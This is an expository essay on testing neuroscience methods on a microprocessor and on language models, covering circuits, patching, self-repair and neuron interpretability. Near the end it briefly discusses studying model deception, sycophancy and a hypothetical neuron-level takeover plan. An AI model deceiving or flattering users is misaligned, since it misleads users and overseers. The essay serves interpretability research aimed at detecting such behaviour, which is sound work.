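A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas brains evolved. *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2021), a blog commentary that borrows the paper's title, objects that evolution leaves relics that a designed chip lacks, and that brains have a lot of redundancy and change over time. Jonas and Kording had already acknowledged many of the differences between the chip and brains, and argued that most of them should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, free of noise and built from one kind of transistor.

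The answer works for noise and size but less well for redundancy. Damage to a chip with few spare parts tends to crash it, and a crash reveals little about what the damaged part does. An animal that loses a few neurons usually keeps behaving, but slightly differently, and the difference can be a clue. NeuWrite West describes a 2018 experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. Some fish swam less vigorously, while others swam more often after losing cells in an area thought to be important for swimming. These results are hard to interpret, but they are more informative than a crash. But redundancy can also hide a part's contribution altogether.

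A processor is also unusual because it can run almost any program. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the code on their cartridges, so searching the chip for parts that belong to one game was bound to mislead. Lesions may be more informative in a circuit that mainly produces swimming. But some nervous systems are like the chip in this respect. The crab's stomach ganglion, for example, produces different rhythms with the same cells.

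The chip's designers also planned its gates, registers and instructions as separate levels. A method that can't find such clear levels is unlikely to find messier ones in a brain. Success on the chip would be weaker evidence than failure, because a method that works only on neatly separated modules could find the adder but lead researchers to see modules in a brain that has none.

The most serious objection is that no good scientist would work like this. Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods, and they ran the analyses without a hypothesis about what the chip was computing. The delay lines in the owl's brain were easier to find because Jeffress had already proposed them. Jonas and Kording agree that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They reply that this strategy depends on someone guessing the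 right model, which may never happen if the brain is too complicated.

That reply doesn't justify the title's suggestion that a neuroscientist couldn't understand the chip. Jonas and Kording don't claim this either, and instead blame neuroscientists' methods, "the approaches they are currently taking". Their results are good evidence against expecting larger recordings and standard analyses to produce an explanation by themselves. We can infer much less from them about research that starts from a specific idea and tests it, like the work on the artificial half-centre in crabs.

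### Later attempts

Wang and Kording tried to improve one of the methods by training an artificial neural network. They disturbed single transistors to establish which ones actually influence which, then trained the network to identify such pairs from ordinary activity. They tested it on transistors and time periods that were not in the training data.

| Method | Average precision | Chance of ranking a causal pair above a non-causal one |
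|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.97 |

Correlation performs very differently on the two scores. In one stretch of activity, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, or one in 120. A method can therefore rank most causal pairs above most others and still fill the top of its list with false positives. Average precision, for which 1 is perfect, is low when this happens. The trained network scored much higher on this measure, and it did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders after training only on Donkey Kong.

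However, Wang and Kording needed the results of a huge number of interventions on the same chip to train the network. A researcher who could collect that many results in an animal would have less need for the method. The network also outputs only a list of influences, and a researcher would still have to do much more work to identify an adder from it.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes artificial networks as a better test bed than a chip. Their units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do, and researchers can record or change any unit. Nobody designs the steps a trained network uses, so researchers usually don't know them in advance. Lindsay considers this an advantage because people who know the answer may credit a method with a discovery they partly supplied themselves. This could happen when someone matches patterns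 to a list of known signals. With a network, the researcher would use the method to form a hypothesis, then test its predictions with new experiments.

This gives up the chip's main advantage, a known answer, and a false explanation can make several correct predictions before it fails. Researchers can keep a known answer by using an artificial network in place of the brain. *System Identification of Neural Systems* used this approach to test the methods neuroscientists use to decide which artificial network best matches a brain. The researchers replaced the brain recordings with activity from known models and checked whether the methods picked out the right one. The methods' success was "quite variable", so a close match between a network and a brain is weaker evidence that the two work the same way than it seems.

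## Finding and testing circuits in artificial neural networks

Many researchers want to explain artificial networks for their own sake. They call this work mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. As with the microprocessor, researchers can record and change any part of the network. They still face many of the problems that physiologists had with lampreys and finches, because full access doesn't settle which parts to name or how to interpret an intervention.

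An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit turns its weighted inputs into a number and passes it on. Much recent work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare to a shared memory. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a head "attends to" a token when it takes information from that token. MLP layers, which are made of ordinary units, process the information at each token. The model then turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

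### Choosing the parts

Unlike most physiologists, an interpretability researcher has the complete wiring diagram from the start, including the exact strength of every connection. But individual units are often a poor basis for explaining what the network does, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties such as a curve in an image or basketball as a topic) than it has units, so it spreads each feature over many units.

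Researchers try to recover these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to rewrite a layer's activity h as a sum of patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity across the units, with a length of 1. Each f, which can't be negative, measures how strongly that pattern is present. There are usually many more patterns than units. A common form of training minimises

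|h − (f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ)|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ)

The first part keeps the sum close to the real activity, the second pushes most of the f values to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name a pattern by looking at the texts or images in which it is strongest.

Suppose a layer has two units. A blue shape produces the activity (1, 0), a triangle (0, 1) and a blue triangle (1, 1). An autoencoder with two patterns can learn "blue" and "triangle", and for a blue triangle both f values are 1, for a total of 2. With room for a third pattern, it can also learn (0.71, 0.71), which reproduces the same activity with a single f of 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours a separate "blue triangle" feature, even though the network has not changed.

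*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues for the general conclusion that these features are not a unique decomposition of the activity. It also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that separately trained autoencoders can differ in their individual features but still cover the same subspaces. In the example, "blue", "triangle" and "blue triangle" all lie in one plane, which is the same whichever features the autoencoder learns. Physiologists faced a similar choice when they sorted the lamprey's neurons into classes.

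### Reading information out of the activity

To find out what a layer represents, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the layer's activity to predict some property of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it.

For example, suppose that a network's answer depends only on unit 1, and that unit 2 is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. A probe can use unit 2 to classify every noun correctly as singular or plural, but forcing unit 2 to 0 changes none of the network's answers. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that found similar differences between what a probe can detect and what a real language model uses. Ravichander and colleagues showed that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and Elazar and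 colleagues showed that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour.

A powerful probe can find a variable that the network never computes. If unit 1 holds A and unit 2 holds B, a probe with layers of its own can learn to output A XOR B, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A probe that only adds up weighted activity can't do this, which is one reason researchers usually prefer simple probes. But a simple probe will miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

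### Removing and replacing activity

Researchers ablate a component to test whether a network uses it, much as neuroscientists silence a neuron. They replace the component's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on another text, and measure how the model's answer changes.

Activation patching is more selective, because it moves activity between two runs of the same network. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Let the score be how far the model rates "Mary" above "John". The experiment has three runs, here with invented scores:

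1. **Clean run.** The model reads the original sentence and scores 3.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". "John" is now the better answer, and the score is −1.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher replaces one head's activity with its activity from the clean run. The score rises to 2.

The two sentences differ by 3 − (−1) = 4 points, and the patch has restored 2 − (−1) = 3 of them:

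3 / 4 = 75%

This tests sufficiency, while putting corrupted activity into the clean run would test necessity. The percentages for different heads needn't add up to 100, because two heads might each restore 75% on their own.

The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the sentence, because patching can detect only information that differs between the two sentences. Both sentences above contain a repeated name, so a head that only signals that some name has occurred twice has the same activity in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. If the corrupted sentence has "Paul gave" instead, no name is repeated, and patching the same head may have a large effect. The percentage restored can also change. If this corruption gave a score of 0 and a patch again raised it to 2, the patch would have restored 67%.

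Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, show how much the choice of replacement activity can matter. They studied sentences like the one about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used ACDC, an automatic search that cuts links between components one at a time and keeps each cut if the output barely changes. The remaining circuits had 353 links on average when the cut links carried activity from a corrupted sentence, and 2,195 when they carried zeros. Activity from a corrupted sentence still carries the information that the text is in English and that a name should come next. Zeros remove this information, so the circuit has to supply it.

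### The circuit for choosing a name

The best-known circuit in a language model performs this same task, called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain a natural behaviour of GPT-2 small from input to output. Most comparable work at the time explained either simple behaviours in small models or complicated behaviours in little detail.

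They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's activity only along a chosen route. This separates a head's direct effect on its target from effects that pass through other heads, much as physiologists try to separate monosynaptic connections from indirect ones. They arrived at a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. The main classes carry out three steps:

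1. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-Inhibition Heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from attending to "John". (The S stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink.)
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Another class of attention heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, lowers the score of whichever name it attends to, which makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

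Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 points. To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that contain three different names. Ordinary task sentences all contain a repeated name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. The circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the average lead.

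They then removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, most of which had contributed little before, had taken over, and the team named them Backup Name Mover Heads. A researcher relying on a necessity test would have concluded that the heads that normally deliver the answer hardly matter.

### Self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked how common this compensation is. They distinguish a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, from how much ablating the head changes that score. In their illustration, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair.

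They ablated the heads of several models one at a time on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B, which belongs to a family of openly available models of different sizes. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor guide to any one token. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

Part of the repair comes from arithmetic. Before the model computes its scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

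change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 12, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27, so a 2% fall in the divisor offsets almost half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider this a rough indication. The change in the divisor also depends on the method of ablation. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros.

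In a second mechanism, some units partly cancel what an earlier head has written. This resembles the example in which x2 inhibited both y1 and y2. If the head adds 1 point and these units respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few units often do much of the cancelling, but they differ from one text to another. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, no unit was among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases.

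So self-repair includes different effects that researchers can't distinguish by ablation alone. The Backup Name Movers show degeneracy because they can do the same job by another route. The change in LayerNorm is closer to diaschisis, a disturbance that the ablation causes elsewhere. Researchers can separate the two by holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value while they ablate the head.

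### The mistakes that the circuit doesn't reproduce

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in fewer than 1% of these sentences, so a circuit can fail to reproduce nearly all of the model's mistakes and still look faithful. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the sentences that the model got right and those that it got wrong separately. With the other heads' outputs set to their averages, the circuit of 26 heads made the same choice as the model in 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but in only 15.2% of those that it got wrong. In the other 84.8%, the circuit chose the right name.

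Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap could arise because the model makes its mistakes by narrow margins, so that any small disturbance would change them. They compared the mistakes with correct answers that the model had given by equally narrow margins, and the gap remained for this circuit.

They then searched for the missing influences and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, which included 225 mistakes, the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did less well. The original circuit therefore explains well how GPT-2 can find the right name, but it leaves out parts that someone would need to explain and correct most of the model's mistakes.

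### Many explanations of one network

If two teams find different circuits for the same task, one may have made a mistake, or more than one circuit may pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in networks small enough to check every candidate. In a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed XOR, they found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

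One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose its activity is A + B. To describe the unit as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold and count any activity above it as 1.

| A | B | Activity | Cut at 0.5: OR | Cut at 1.5: AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both readings fit the recordings perfectly. Interventions rule out some readings, but Méloux and colleagues found that more than one can remain. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that responded to swapped activity exactly as an algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

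The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. It fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least for up to four gates, probably because this left fewer spare units. Large language models do far more tasks but also have far more units, so the results from these toy networks don't predict how many interpretations to expect in large language models.

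Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small by repeating a search with a penalty for reusing links. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 links, produced the right name every time but shared only 96 links, or 4.1% of all the links in either. Across 20 searches, only 11 links appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation.

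The experiments don't quite support this conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested each circuit with every other link set to zero and checked only which of two names scored higher. This shows what the circuit can do without the rest of the model, just as testing half a lamprey spinal cord in a dish shows what that half can do alone. A stricter test also leaves fewer alternative circuits. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their links when circuits only had to choose the right name, but 34% when they had to match the model's scores for all possible tokens.

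The smallest circuit in the study illustrates the problem. Its three links run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to one attention head, and from that head to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues classed this head as a Negative Name Mover, which works against the right answer in the intact model. It probably succeeds alone because the circuit leaves out the components that normally steer its attention. It may then lower the score of every name in the sentence, and lower "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. That would be something the head can do, but not how GPT-2 normally finds "Mary".

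### When different circuits do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model computes. In the copying task it used, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four ranges of frequency in the training text, plus a mixed set, and ran ACDC three times per set on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

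The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but in the largest model most of the variation came from repeating the search. Two circuits from different frequency ranges shared on average 37% of all the links in either, and two from the same range shared only 39%. The differences are therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the links the search had found for only one range and added them to the links common to all. These extra links improved accuracy on the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model, whereas specialised links should have helped mainly with their own range. The links shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also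 trained small networks to use two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms in those networks.

This differs from the degeneracy in the simulations of the lobster's stomach rhythm, where different networks produced the same output. Here one unchanged network yielded different diagrams, so two diagrams with few links in common are weak evidence for two mechanisms unless someone has tested each circuit on the other's inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look for specialisation within a single component, so a head could still handle rare and common words in different ways.

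They also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing links if even one belongs to the circuit. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the links the search had selected.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, as physiologists looked for Jeffress's delay lines in the owl. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for whether the network implements the algorithm. It requires each intervention on the algorithm's variables to have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network's activity.

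Suppose a network reads four items, a, b, c and d, and answers yes if a = b and c = d, or if neither pair matches. A candidate algorithm first works out whether a = b, then whether c = d, and compares the results. To test it, a researcher gives the network an input in which both pairs match, so the answer is yes. The researcher then replaces the activity that supposedly represents "a = b" with activity from an input in which a and b differ. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change to no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

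The researcher also needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back. Most studies allow only linear maps, which in practice amount to rotating the activity, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. A match therefore can't show which of those algorithms the network uses.

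Two of the assumptions matter most. The first is that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no information about the input is lost. The second is that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activity that would produce it. A complicated enough map can then compute the algorithm's variable itself and write back whatever activity makes the network give the required answer. The map does the computing that the researcher attributes to the network, just as a powerful probe can compute XOR itself.

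The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps to match a simple algorithm to Pythia models on the task of choosing a name. They reached 100% accuracy, even with untrained models that had random weights. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only in the fully trained model.

Their experiment also suggests testing each map on an untrained network as a control. If the map does as well there as on the trained network, the match is not evidence of what the network has learned. Tests of connectome models use a randomly connected network for the same purpose. Linear maps are less likely to fit an untrained network as well as a trained one, but they can miss information that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and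 note that researchers who use probes never settled the same question.

### Five principles applied to the GPT-2 circuit

Hu and colleagues drew on the history of neuroscience to propose five principles for moving from such results to claims about mechanisms:

1. Treat the choice of parts, such as units, heads or features, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish the information that a network represents from the information that it uses.
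3. Distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Once the parts have roles, find out how they depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same when conditions or models change, then reconsider the choice of parts.

They add that every result depends on how it was measured. Their neuroscience examples include the finch experiments on Nif, for the third principle, and the mouse experiments on ALM, for the fourth. They haven't shown that studies that follow the principles reach better explanations, but the circuit for choosing a name has been studied closely enough to try the principles on it.

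Zhang and colleagues scored the 26 heads on a scale where 1 is the full model's average lead. The circuit scored 0.956 when they replaced the other heads' activity with its average, but 0.644 when they replaced it with activity from individual sentences with three different names. Researchers who report how much of the behaviour the circuit explains should also report which replacement they used.

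**Choice of parts.** Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and left the MLP layers running. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. Their diagram therefore omits some processing that the task requires. Heads may also be too coarse a unit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found in 2026 that the same Name Mover Head can receive or carry different signals in differently worded sentences while keeping its general role.

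The S-Inhibition Heads might make the Name Movers avoid either the word "John" or the place in the sentence where "John" first appeared. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues patched the earlier heads that supply the S-Inhibition Heads with this information. Patching in activity from sentences with altered position information reduced the model's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Activity from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. This is strong evidence that the earlier heads mainly pass on a position, which a probe that found both kinds of information could not have shown.

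**Causal role.** The team also tested whether Name Mover Heads copy names. They calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, as the proposed roles imply, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the longer text didn't cause the increase. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

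The circuit's organisation is the weakest part of the explanation. If the circuit contains every part that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. It did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09 points, or 87% of the model's normal lead. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in ways that nobody could interpret. The diagram gives plausible roles to individual heads, but it can't be used to predict how the model will perform when several fail together.

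*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that earlier studies found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and a different one that is consistent across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva compared the models without interpreting them. They made variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, then checked whether the model's activity was more similar to that of its own variants than to that of another model. A score of 1 means that the two models are indistinguishable by this comparison. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two.

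The circuits may therefore differ in more than the names of their heads. However, two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 more than the rest did, and Sun and Toneva couldn't establish why. Similar activity is also only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm. Researchers could test one step directly by repeating the position experiment in a Pythia model. If its later heads also avoid a position and largely ignore which name is there, the two families share that step even though different circuits carry it out.

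## How much of an artificial network needs to be understood

The 26-head circuit explains one behavior of GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million weights, and it leaves out whatever causes most of the model's mistakes. The largest language models now have trillions of weights and a wide range of abilities. If each ability took as much work to explain as this one did, a newer model would be in use long before anyone finished. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to aim for a full explanation of a network, a theory of how networks learn, or just enough understanding to solve a particular problem.

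### What complete access changes

An interpretability researcher with full access to a model has almost everything that physiologists lack.

| | Nervous system | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Mapped in a few small animals, without most cell properties | Every weight known exactly |
| Recording | Usually a sample of cells, with noise | Every unit, without noise |
| Repeating a trial | The animal has changed since the last one | The same run, exactly |
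| Intervention | Can leak into neighbouring cells | Changes only the chosen numbers |
| Learning rule | Partly known | Written in the training code |
| Basic parts | Cells, though their classes are disputed | Disputed |

Access on this scale prevents some of the errors described earlier. Researchers don't have to infer the links between components from four recorded pairs, as with the lamprey's excitatory interneurons, or check whether a drug has leaked into an adjacent area. Timing matters less because a network's weights normally stay fixed during testing, whereas the finches' brains adapted to a lesion over hours. Undoing an ablation also restores the original network.

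Other errors can still occur in artificial networks. Parts of a network can still compensate for a disabled part, but they do so within a single run, as when backup heads took over from the Name Movers. Even perfect recordings can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit them. And researchers can label a pattern of activity "deception" as easily as physiologists can write that a circuit "mediates" a behaviour. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) pointed out that we know a trained artificial network's connections, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and every training example, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

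### Whether neurons are usable parts

Physiologists may argue about how to classify neurons, but they agree that neurons are real parts of a brain. Interpretability researchers don't agree on what the real parts of an artificial network are. Many gave up on single neurons because of superposition and turned to the features that sparse autoencoders extract. By 2025 that approach was in trouble too. Different teams had produced conflicting maps of the same model, and features that had seemed well defined turned out to be vague, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

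In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. The standard example of superposition was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that such neurons mostly group related things. On this reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

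Cammarata also made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these "poles" had one main job, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, the figure was about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

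Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. With a loose definition, one can give almost any neuron a single meaning by widening the description until it covers every example. A description is more convincing if it predicts which new inputs will activate the neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and concluded that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

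Another approach is to study what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both when the text calls for the name of a Gospel writer and when it calls for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron makes the same contribution even though the inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

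These results suggest that neurons are better units for understanding a network than most researchers had assumed, but they don't show how neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Nanda adds a far-fetched example in which a neuron for pointed objects could, when it fires together with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and nobody can check all of the roughly 47 billion pairs for unexpected combinations.

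This may be why estimates of progress differ so widely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. Labelling nine neurons in ten would produce an excellent inventory, but the four-step standard for circuits also requires using that inventory in a model that reproduces the behaviour.

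### Studying the training instead of the result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest looking for the explanation in the code that defines the network and how it learns. A programmer can write this code for a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines, and students understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog.

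Their argument depends on compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out a great deal that would improve play. Networks that classify photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Reading those numbers aloud at one a second would take about 28 hours and would not help a listener understand the network.

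Lillicrap and Kording think that trained networks are hard to describe compactly because of the complexity of the world they learn about, rather than anything in the networks themselves. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No formula generates these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. They therefore doubt that anyone will find a compact description of the trained network that also works. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but each neuron may be different. The network's architecture, objective and learning rule can be described compactly, and Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn.

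The training recipe is worth understanding, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular model needs to know about that model. Two developers could run the same code on different data and get one model that flatters its users and one that doesn't.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument also allows more exceptions than its conclusion suggests. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. The hard part of this task is finding which points in the two images show the same spot. They traced the weights and found that the network mainly suppressed false matches instead of looking for true ones. This explanation is short and surprising. Lillicrap and Kording accept that short explanations exist for simple problems, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. Their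 argument therefore counts only against a short explanation of everything a network has learned, and leaves room for short explanations of some of the things it does.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful about the training process itself. They point out that nothing about it is hidden. In its simplest form, each step changes the weights θ by

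θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L measures the network's error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The obstacle is complexity, because this simple rule acts on an enormous number of weights that all affect each other.

One success concerns the learning rate. Developers used to find a good value by trial and error, and the best value for a small network was wrong for a large one. Theorists worked out how to write it as

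η = η₀ × widthᶜ

where width is the number of units in a layer and the theory supplies the exponent c. If c is −1, for example, a network ten times as wide needs a learning rate a tenth as large. Developers can then find η₀ cheaply on a small model and use it on a large one. This is a real prediction about training, and it says nothing about what the finished model believes or wants.

Simon and colleagues accept that limit. They compare their proposed theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. Their theory would mostly describe averages, and they expect it to be a long time before it applies to language models. Meanwhile, it could be used to test assumptions that interpretability researchers now take on trust, such as the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity.

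### Choosing a level and a condition

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), by He and colleagues, applies Marr's three levels of analysis to artificial networks. Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, because addition gives the right total whatever the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, it might add digits from right to left and carry. At the implementation level, it uses wheels or transistors.

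He and colleagues also treat deception at each level. A researcher could ask when a model misleads people and what it gains from it, then how it represents the truth and the false statement, and then which heads and units carry those representations. The answers at each level constrain the others. For example, a head that seems to produce lies is a poor candidate if it is just as active when the model writes fiction, and only a careful study of behaviour would include fiction as a comparison. The levels may not fit together neatly, but the framework keeps researchers from offering a list of heads as an answer to a question about motives.

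A researcher can also limit the conditions under which a network's behavior needs to be explained. Neuroscientists at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior began with a detailed computer model of a neuron in a rat's cortex, with thousands of sections and synapses. They asked only what determines the neuron's spikes when something touches a whisker of an anaesthetised rat. They grouped the incoming signals by type, distance from the cell body and time of arrival, then fitted a weight to each group.

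Three features were enough to predict the detailed model's spikes with 97% accuracy: where on the cell the inputs arrived, when they arrived, and whether the neuron had just fired. Inputs more than about half a millimetre from the cell body had little effect. Seven model neurons with very different shapes and membrane properties performed much the same computation.

Reduction worked here partly because the condition was narrow. When a rat actively moves its whiskers, the reduced model needs more features. The researchers gained a simple account by giving up generality, as modellers do when they reduce a stomach circuit to two equations. They hadn't tried the method on a language model, but it suggests a way to make the task smaller. Someone worried about deception could study the situations in which deceiving people would help a model finish its task, and ignore unrelated knowledge, such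 as what the model knows about balloons.

### The case against full explanation

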